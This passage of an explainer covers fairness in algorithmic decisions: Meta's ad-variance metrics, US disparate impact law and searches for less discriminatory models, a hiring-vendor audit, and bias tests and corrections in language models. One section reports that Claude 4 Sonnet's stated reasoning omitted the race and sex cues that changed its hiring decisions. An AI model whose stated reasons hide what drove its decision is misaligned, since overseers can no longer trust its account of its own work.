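Only the first correction gives any additional man a chance to see the ad. Imana and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times. They recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached, which would rule out the repeated showings in the third row. They also suggest requiring that total impressions do not fall, which would rule out the last row.

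Coverage has a different weakness, because an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Meta is allowed to leave 19% of ads above the 10% limit for race, and it could choose the largest ones. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this might matter using a sample of about 33,000 political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The largest 19% of the ads had 78.9% of the impressions. Under the 5% limit for race, Meta can exempt 39% of ads, and the largest 39% had 90.3% of the impressions. There is no evidence that Meta has exempted large ads on purpose, and housing ads may be distributed differently. Imana and colleagues propose separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would fix this weakness with little downside.

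A 10% limit can also allow an ad to exclude a small group completely. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 10% and an ad reaches none of them, the variance is still only 10% as long as one other group receives all their impressions, so the ad complies. A separate limit for each group, relative to its size, would detect such an exclusion.

The formula can also fail to detect disparities between combinations of groups. If Black women, Black men, white women and white men each have an eligible ratio of 25%, Meta could show an ad only to Black women and white men, in equal numbers, with zero variance by either race or sex. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer based on the audit, Ebadolahi (2025) criticises the system for ignoring such combinations, as well as characteristics such as disability and national origin. Ebadolahi also wants a target that does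 not depend on earlier ad delivery. In the first example above, women had a higher eligible ratio than men only because Meta had shown them more ads in the previous month.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues then tested a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They ran 36 such comparisons with the same six ads. In the vast majority, splitting the budget reached more people of each race and of each sex, at a lower cost per person.

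This is good evidence that Meta's system is not the cheapest way to reach a mixed audience. It does not show that splitting the budget would meet the settlement's targets, because equal spending might not produce equal delivery. If reaching 1,000 people costs $5 in one group and $10 in another, equal budgets reach twice as many people in the first. If each person reached sees the ad once and each group makes up half of the eligible audience, the variance would be about 17%. The comparison also leaves out clicks, which may matter more to an advertiser than reach.

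Housing advertisers could not adopt the method themselves because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options based on race or sex. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budgets for them, using its current estimates of race. The current system needs those estimates only for group totals, but separate campaigns would require Meta to assign each person to a racial group before showing an ad. The method is easier to explain and audit, but it would remove one of the system's main privacy protections.

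### After June 2026

Meta's obligation to run the system and the court's power to enforce it were both due to end with the settlement's term on June 27, 2026. As of November 2025, the docket reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* had no entries after January 2023, so it showed no extension or early end to the term.

It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then. Austin did not announce an end to it in the account, which was last updated in December 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists no compliance report after 2024.

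The Fair Housing Act would still apply to Meta after the term ended. The department gave up its claims over conduct before the settlement and promised not to bring a related suit during the term, so it could still sue over later conduct once the term ended. But it would have to prove discrimination in court, whereas under the settlement it only had to compare Meta's coverage figures with the agreed targets.

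## The search for less discriminatory models in US lending and hiring

Meta had exact targets because it negotiated them in a settlement. Most US lenders and employers have no such targets and must work out from general discrimination law how large a disparity they can defend and what they may do to reduce it. Since 2025, federal agencies have stopped enforcing much of the law on unintended disparities.

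### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying one policy to everyone when that policy disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, describe a test with three steps:

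1. The plaintiff shows that a policy has a disparate impact, usually a gap in selection rates.
2. The defendant shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need with a smaller disparity.

A firm that tries to remove a disparate impact can commit disparate treatment. In 2009, in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because they favoured white candidates. The city could lawfully have thrown them out only if it had strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact. A lender faces the same problem. In the loan example, the bank can equalise approval rates by approving 200 of group B's low applicants, but it would then refuse identical applicants from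 group A because of their group.

It therefore matters when a firm uses the sensitive attribute. If the rule uses group membership at decision time, as separate cut-offs do, two people with identical files can get different answers. If the firm instead adds a constraint to the training objective, it needs only the groups of past applicants, and the finished rule treats identical files alike. A more cautious option is to train ordinary models without group data and use the data only to compare their disparities. However, a flexible model trained to close a gap between groups may learn to infer membership from proxies and favour people accordingly, which weakens the distinction between using the attribute in training and using it at decision time.

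### Ten applicants and 45 equally accurate models

Comparing finished models is useful only if they differ. Black and colleagues illustrate why they often do with ten people and several models that are equally accurate but wrong about different people. To put numbers on this, suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and three of each would repay. A model with 80% accuracy makes two mistakes, and there are 45 possible pairs of people it could be wrong about. Four kinds of pair are:

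| The model's two mistakes | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a man and a woman who would repay | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Approves a man and a woman who would default | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Approves a man who would default, refuses a woman who would repay | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Refuses a man who would repay, approves a woman who would default | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Of the 45 possible models, 25 approve men and women at the same rate, 10 favour men by 40 percentage points and 10 favour women by 40 points. A developer who checks only accuracy has no reason to prefer one to another. Researchers call this model multiplicity. In practice, the variation comes from choices such as the features, the training records and the random numbers used to start training.

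Mistakes cannot be distributed this freely in real models, which have to treat people with the same features alike. In the loan example, approving the high applicants is the only rule that reaches 80% accuracy, so the bank has no equally accurate alternative. Multiplicity helps when a model falls short of the fairness–accuracy frontier, or when the firm accepts a small loss of accuracy. Black and colleagues count two models as equivalent if their performance differs by less than a threshold that suits the context. If the bank gave up two percentage points of accuracy, it could narrow its 40-point gap by about three points without using group membership.

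### The case for a duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that firms in lending, housing and employment should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before using one with a disparate impact. Their main reason is that rejected applicants rarely have the data, money or expertise to build a rival model, while developers already train many models in search of accuracy and could compare the models' disparities with little extra effort. They also argue that a firm can hardly call its model necessary if a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity.

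They argue that the burden of finding an alternative has never rested entirely on plaintiffs. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative had a smaller racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court described the third step, in which the plaintiff supplies the alternative, but it did not expressly reject the earlier approach. Federal guidelines from 1978 still called for employers to look for alternatives when checking that a test was valid. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 left the question open by referring to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before a Supreme Court decision that had made such cases harder to win.

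Black and colleagues give the example of Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning. An independent monitor looked for alternatives to one of its models and found some with smaller disparities and comparable performance, without exploring every stage of development. This evidence is useful because it comes from a working lender, but it doesn't establish how much other firms would gain. Black and colleagues accept that a search may find only a small improvement or cost more than a firm can afford.

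### When a smaller gap is not a real improvement

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that a court cannot identify a better model just by measuring accuracy and disparity on existing data. Suppose the court measures accuracy on the lender's development records and disparity on a later group of applicants. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves only the people in the records who repaid and everyone in the later group. This rule would have perfect accuracy on the records and no disparity in the later group, but it would be useless for new applicants.

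Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that a court can *reasonably project* to be at least as accurate and to have a significantly smaller disparity. If both models are of the same type, their results on data that wasn't used to develop either model are a good basis for the projection. Comparing a lender's simple formula with a plaintiff's complex neural network is harder, because the network may have done well only by fitting quirks of the data.

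A lender may choose at random between two models that look equally good, and later applications may show that the model it rejected had the smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a court should use only the data available before deployment to decide whether the lender did something wrong. The court has good reason to use all the data when it decides what the lender should do next.

Laufer and colleagues also calculate when a disparity is mathematically unavoidable. In the loan example, a bank that knew who would repay could equalise approval rates by refusing 120 good borrowers in group A, and its decisions would still be 88% accurate. By their formula, any rule with up to 88% accuracy therefore has an alternative that is at least as accurate and has no gap in approval rates. They conclude that firms can rarely defend a disparity as mathematically unavoidable. But the alternative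 may be impossible to build, because the bank's score does not identify which individuals will repay. The most accurate equal-rate rule the bank can use is 68% accurate. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model may not achieve every combination of accuracy and disparity their formula allows, so a court should not treat the formula as evidence that a usable alternative exists.

Even if a lender knew the true repayment probability for every kind of applicant, finding the model with the smallest gap would be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The lender has to approve or refuse each kind of applicant so that the totals come out right, which resembles choosing numbers from a list that add up to an exact sum. Laufer and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can still get as close to the smallest gap as the lender likes, so a firm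 could not use computational hardness as an excuse if the law ignored tiny improvements. But the approximation assumes perfect knowledge of the population, so it does not make learning from ordinary records easy.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search. They trained 100 similar models at a time by resampling the training records or changing the random seed, picked the model with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100 on the Adult census data. Utility is the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

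| Model | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | How often the chosen model had the smallest gap on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled records | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |

The random forests improved on both measures, but only slightly. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the initial gap was also tiny, the search did not significantly reduce it. The last column shows that a firm searching in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to have a smaller gap. A court that punished firms for having "considered and rejected" such models would discourage them from searching.

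### Deciding when to stop

A firm can always train another model, so a duty to search for less discriminatory ones needs a limit. Official guidance on cost has been inconsistent. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) note that the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative. They treat the search as an optimal stopping problem, in which each newly trained model adds to the cost and the searcher must decide when training another is no longer worthwhile.

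Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value the firm puts on reducing the gap by one unit. The firm should stop when the expected reduction from another model is no more than γ = c/b. If u is the smallest gap so far, then

expected reduction = P(next model has a gap below u) × average reduction when it does

The firm does not know either factor, so Hays and colleagues put an upper bound on each. The average reduction cannot exceed u, since the gap cannot fall below zero. After t models, where t is at least 2, the bound on the probability is

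p̄ₜ = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here δ is the chance of error that the firm accepts. On average, the next model has at most a 1 in t + 1 chance of being the best so far, because each of the t + 1 models is equally likely to be the best. The bound is higher to allow for the possibility that the first t models happen to be unusually poor.

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Fix a random training procedure, γ and δ.
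2. Train a model and discard it if it does not meet the firm's business needs.
3. Measure its gap on data outside its training set, and update u.
4. Stop if u × p̄ₜ is below γ. Otherwise return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the expected reduction from one more model is at most γ, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bounds hold for every t at once, so the firm can look at the results after each model without invalidating the guarantee. The expected reduction from each extra model is no larger than from the one before, so a longer search would not be worth its cost either.

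Suppose the smallest gap is 10 percentage points and stays there, and δ is 5%.

| Models trained | Bound on the chance of improvement | Bound on the expected reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 50 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.10 |

If γ is half a percentage point, the algorithm stops after 158 models. The firm can stop sooner if it assumes that models with smaller gaps are at least as rare as those with larger ones. The average reduction is then at most u/2, and 70 models are enough.

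With limited data, the model that looks best usually does so partly by chance, so its true gap tends to be larger than its measured gap. The guarantee assumes this effect does not shrink as the search continues.

Hays and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data, an employment task from the newer census data and mortgage applications from New York, comparing white people with everyone else. For each of three model types, they trained a pool of 5,000 models on a sample of 3,000 records, and repeated this with 45 samples. The gap between the two groups often varied by about 20 percentage points within a pool, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could lower accuracy by about five points.

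A short search was enough in these experiments. After about 60 models, training another would reduce the gap by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than 10 models were enough. The algorithm did not have this information, so it typically trained tens of models more than necessary, and even more for logistic regression and the mortgage data. A second version, which used the results so far to estimate the likely size of further reductions, did no better. Hays and colleagues put the computing cost of about four million models at $165. Real lenders train on far more records and features, so each model would cost more and the gaps would probably vary less between models.

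The guarantee covers only repeats of the same training procedure. A firm whose procedure hardly varies could obtain a valid certificate after training hundreds of nearly identical models, even if other features or a constraint in the training objective would have halved the gap. Hays and colleagues present their method as one part of a wider search, and a regulator should ask how the firm chose the procedure before accepting the certificate. The method also doesn't determine how much a firm should value a smaller gap. But the point at which a firm stops training models shows roughly how it weighed that value against the cost of training, and a court could question that judgment.

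### A hiring vendor with 156 clients

A firm can search carefully for a less discriminatory model and still have a disparity after deployment, and outsiders rarely get the data to check. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from the hiring vendor pymetrics covering 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. Pymetrics recommends applicants who score at least 0.5, and employers usually reject the rest.

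US regulators traditionally use the four-fifths rule to detect adverse impact. A selection process raises concern if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers, which pooled all positions, found no such difference. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but not when they tested each position separately.

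| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate divided by that of white applicants, all positions pooled | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact, among those with enough data | 10.6% of 772 | 5.3% of 883 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Additional recommendations if those positions had matched the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

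Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain the difference. Suppose 300 Black and 100 white applicants apply for a warehouse position, and the model recommends 80% of each group. For a finance position, 100 Black and 300 white applicants apply, and the model recommends 30% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones. Pooling the positions gives recommendation rates of 67.5% for Black applicants and 65% for white applicants, although the finance model recommends Black applicants half as often as white ones. The finance disparity doesn't show in the pooled rates because most of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, which has the higher recommendation rate.

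Federal guidelines call for assessing each job separately, but guidance on New York City's hiring-algorithm law allows a vendor to combine data from several employers for its audit. Bommasani and colleagues recommend testing each position separately. With hundreds of tests, some differences will appear significant by chance, so the table uses a correction. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6%.

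Disparities remained even though pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before using it. The study does not establish why. One possible explanation, consistent with Laufer and colleagues' warning, is that the applicants for a particular job may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics tested its model.

Showing adverse impact is also only the first step of the legal test. The study did not examine whether the games predict job performance or whether a less discriminatory model was available, so it does not show that any employer broke the law. About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to be too low as a result, because they could not count those applicants and had to leave out positions where too few applicants reported it.

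They also found that 10% of applicants to four positions, and 4% of applicants to ten, received no recommendation for any of them. Both rates were higher than they would have been if decisions for each position had been independent. No such excess appeared in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. In a simulation, every applicant sampled would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of 495 pymetrics models, so none of them was unsuitable for every position. This is a further reason to take multiplicity seriously, because when an employer's arbitrary choice between equally accurate models leads to a rejection, applying elsewhere helps less if other employers use the same vendor.

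### The federal retreat and the states' response

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the order as telling agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The changes since then affect lending and hiring differently.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had recognised disparate impact through an "effects test" in its Regulation B, worded in 1977. Its new rule, in force since July 21, 2026, removes the test and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which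 had given lenders a lawful way to direct credit to disadvantaged groups. Berry's (2026) *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued on October 29, 2026, to challenge the CFPB's rule, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such case.

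In employment, the statute provides for disparate impact claims, so an agency cannot abolish them. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the disparate impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling. Private and state-law claims survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The opinion still weakens the argument that employers have a duty to search for less discriminatory alternatives. According to a second National Law Review article, it requires the plaintiff to prove that a practice is unreasonable and rejects the EEOC's guidelines on validating tests. Black and colleagues had relied on such guidelines to argue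 that employers should look for alternatives themselves.

Disparate impact claims in housing also have a firmer basis than an agency rule, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them. The executive order can stop federal agencies from bringing such cases, but it cannot overturn that decision.

Some states have promised to continue enforcement. In the State Attorneys General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, 14 attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, state that disparate impact liability remains lawful and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite statutes. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex requirements for California employers that screen applicants with AI. A national lender or employer therefore still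 has a legal reason to look for less discriminatory models, but that reason now depends more on where its applicants live and who is willing to sue.

### Do disparate impact rules lead to quotas?

The Justice Department mainly objects that the threat of liability encourages employers, and can "even coerce" them, to base decisions on race, according to a passage quoted in CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. An employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust the racial makeup of its hires until a suit seems unlikely, which would amount to a quota. T. Elliot Gaiser, who wrote the opinion, argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but has never guaranteed equal outcomes, according to the law firm Manatt. The opinion leaves some room for liability, including for arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job, according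 to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects this reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows replies that the law forbids only *unjustified* disparate impact and protects workers of every race and sex. An employer may keep a requirement that the job needs, provided there is no less discriminatory alternative. Burrows cites a 2021 settlement for women whom a trucking company had turned away because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already worked as drivers. Dropping the test removed a barrier without requiring the company to hire any particular number of women.

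Burrows describes the legal test correctly, but the objection is about what employers do to avoid facing it. In the loan example, the bank approves group B at half the rate of group A, well below four-fifths. It could defend this by showing that its rule is the most accurate available, but a trial is expensive and uncertain, so the bank is under pressure to raise B's approval rate instead. The way to reach four-fifths with the least loss of accuracy is to approve 120 of B's low applicants. This lowers accuracy from 80% to 72.8% and requires the bank to use group membership, which is another legal risk.

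A documented search for less discriminatory models reduces this pressure because it gives the firm a defence that doesn't depend on reaching a particular number. Some opponents will still object that choosing a model for its effect on racial groups is itself a racial decision. That objection has some force, but the firm chooses the model before anyone applies and uses the same rule for everyone, which is much further from a quota than adjusting results after seeing who passed.

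### European rules on data for correcting bias

A search for less discriminatory models requires data on group membership, and EU data protection law generally restricts the processing of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must secure the data, limit their reuse, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. Bommasani and colleagues expect hiring systems like the one they studied to be classed as high-risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

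Article 10(5) permits a provider to use sensitive data to correct bias, but it does not specify a bias criterion or how large a gap is acceptable. It also does not authorise separate cut-offs for different groups, which EU equality law still governs. A provider must still obtain the data, and the exception does not oblige applicants to disclose their race, so it would not have filled in the missing answers in the pymetrics records.

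## Language models and bias criteria for general-purpose systems

The hiring vendor pymetrics trained a separate model for each client, so an auditor could check each model against that client's applicants. An employer can now paste a résumé into a general-purpose language model and ask whether to interview the candidate. The same model may also assess a mortgage application or answer a question about military law. No single recorded label covers all these tasks, and there is no fixed set of decisions for which a developer could equalise approval rates.

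Developers train language models in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and it picks up whatever associations between groups, jobs and character the text contains. In the second, called post-training, the developer adjusts the model using ratings of its answers by people or other models. These ratings take the place of the recorded label and can be biased in the same way.

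### Where a bias term can enter

Raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt. From their choices, the developer trains a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. The developer then trains the language model, π, to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from the old ones. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for this change. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* that a large β preserves the original model's bias as well as its abilities.

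This objective can turn a small bias in the reward into a large difference in behaviour. Suppose a model answers requests for career advice bluntly half the time and soothingly half the time, regardless of who asks. The reward model scores the blunt answer 0.1 higher if the prompt mentions a man, and the soothing answer 0.1 higher if it mentions a woman. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.1/β). With β = 0.1, prompts that mention a man get the blunt answer 73% of the time, and prompts that mention a woman get it 27% of the time. With β = 0.05, the figures are 88% and 12%.

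A developer can try to prevent this in the training examples, in the reward or with an added penalty. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people. The model treated groups similarly but was not very helpful. Ordinary reward-based training then made it more helpful but widened the differences between groups, so the earlier training on prompts without people did not stop the model from learning bias from the reward.

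Choi and colleagues change the reward by training the reward model under a constraint, with a multiplier that penalizes violations much as one player does in the game described earlier. Their version of demographic parity requires the reward model to give the raters' preferred answer about the same probability of winning in every group. They tested three small models on BBQ, a set of questions that check whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the right answer is "not enough information". The bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for one model and from about 12 to 9 for the other two, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. But the reward model itself picked the answers in this test, so the result doesn't show how a language model trained on that reward would behave. The criterion is also limited, because a reward model that reproduces the raters' prejudices equally well for every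 group would satisfy it.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) instead calls for nearly equal average rewards across groups. Since each group has its own mix of prompts, unequal averages could simply mean that one group asked harder questions.

A penalty on matched prompts avoids that problem. Take two prompts that differ only in a stated group, and let μ and μ′ be the average rewards of the model's answers to each. The objective becomes

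average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀) − λ × ½(μ − μ′)²

A reward model's scores for different prompts have no common scale. Demir and colleagues found that a widely available reward model scored an identical answer about 0.24 points higher, on average, when the prompt said "white" instead of "black", or "male" instead of "female". A gap between μ and μ′ may therefore come from the scoring rather than the answers. Their preferred method rewords the answers about a man to refer to a woman, scores both sets under the woman's prompt, and then does the reverse.

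Three other language models judged this method's open-ended answers the most consistent, and it kept most of the gain in helpfulness. It slowed the growth of bias during training but did not prevent it. A stricter penalty, which made the model's word-by-word probabilities similar under both prompts, did well on multiple-choice tests, but the model's longer answers included remarks about the person's group. Here again, the model met the surrogate criterion while the disparity remained. The experiments cover one small model and two comparisons (black and white, female and male), and the rewording rules cannot handle names.

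### Changing only the name

The most common test for bias in a finished language model is borrowed from labour economics. Researchers send the model the same résumé twice, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans, and compare the answers.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interview only with the white-associated name | 20 | 100 |
| Interview only with the Black-associated name | 0 | 100 |
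| Same answer with both names | 980 | 800 |
| Gap in interview rates | 2 points | 0 points |
| Résumés for which the name changed the answer | 2% | 20% |

Model 2 satisfies demographic parity exactly, although ten times as many of its decisions depended on the name. A report that gives only the demographic parity gap would make Model 2 look like the better model.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, wanted to interview only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching answers:

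(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. A small Llama model from 2024 favoured Black-associated names by 3.0 points, but its answers differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Some of those differences would probably also appear between two white-associated names, because small changes in wording affect language models' answers. An auditor needs to compare pairs of white-associated names as well to know how many of the differences are related to race.

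The test is narrower than counterfactual fairness because it changes nothing but the name, and a name can also suggest social class or nationality.

### What realistic detail does

Early tests of this kind suggested that a simple instruction to ignore race and sex was enough to prevent bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether that holds in conditions closer to real hiring. They used real résumés from information technology and four anti-bias instructions. With a bare prompt, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

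When the prompt included Meta's details, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The top-10% test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points, and any bias that appeared favoured Black over white and female over male candidates. The bias persisted at a similar size after Karvonen and Marks deleted a likely cause, the language about diversity from Meta's careers page.

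Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for features of hiring, loan and admission applications that significantly change a model's decisions but do not appear in its stated reasons.

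Removing names would not be enough either. Karvonen and Marks tested candidates whose race was signalled only by membership of a college's alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones. The models still favoured the candidates from the Black colleges.

### Editing the model's internal representation

Since instructions proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks changed the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, v, called its activations. The edit has three steps:

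1. Average the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after rescaling and normalising to length 1, gives a direction u that tracks race.
2. Measure how far each average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
3. While the model reads an application, replace every v with v − (v·u − b)u, where v·u is how far v lies along u.

Suppose the two averages lie at 2 and 6, so b is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves to 4, and so does one at 2.3. The rest of the activations stay the same, but that direction no longer indicates race. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex. They found the directions using invented scenarios and then applied them to real résumés, so the edit is less likely to work only on the cases it was built from.

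The edit cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test and usually to under 1, including when the college was the only indication of race. The researchers measured the edit's effect on other abilities with MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
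| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The method's side effects were negligible for two models and noticeable for the smallest. Average acceptance rates in the unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. An employer needs access to the model's internal workings to use this method, which rules out most commercial services unless the vendor does the editing. The prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions, so they were still simpler than real screening.

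### Newer tests disagree

Results from 2026 do not settle which groups language models favour. Gao and colleagues found that every model released since 2024 either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black-associated names. The table gives results for five of the models they tested, where positive numbers mean the model favoured white or male candidates.

| Model | Racial gap (points) | Gap by sex (points) |
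|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

They interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, followed by a move towards neutrality by OpenAI's models. The evidence for a reversal is weak because the older generation consists of a single model. The evidence that recent models no longer favour white names in this task is much stronger.

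Results differ on other tasks. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of this gap came from the descriptions of the candidates, which used words such as "technical" in the male versions and "understanding" in the female ones. When the descriptions were identical, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models if the prompt told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four if the prompt told it to act as a senior expert.

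The disadvantaged group is different in lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model received every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood's income level and minority share and once with those of a nearby, mostly white neighbourhood of similar income. Three of the models refused the original version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. The same model favoured Black-associated names most strongly in the hiring test of Gao and colleagues, so describing a language model as biased for or against a group makes little sense without naming the task.

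The fourth model in the mortgage study, from Mistral, refused the two versions of the applications at almost the same rate. But when it refused both versions, it usually listed more reasons for the version from the minority neighbourhood, which would leave that applicant with more to fix before reapplying. Anti-bias instructions did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. Real lenders had refused all the applications, so the study cannot show how the models would treat stronger applicants.

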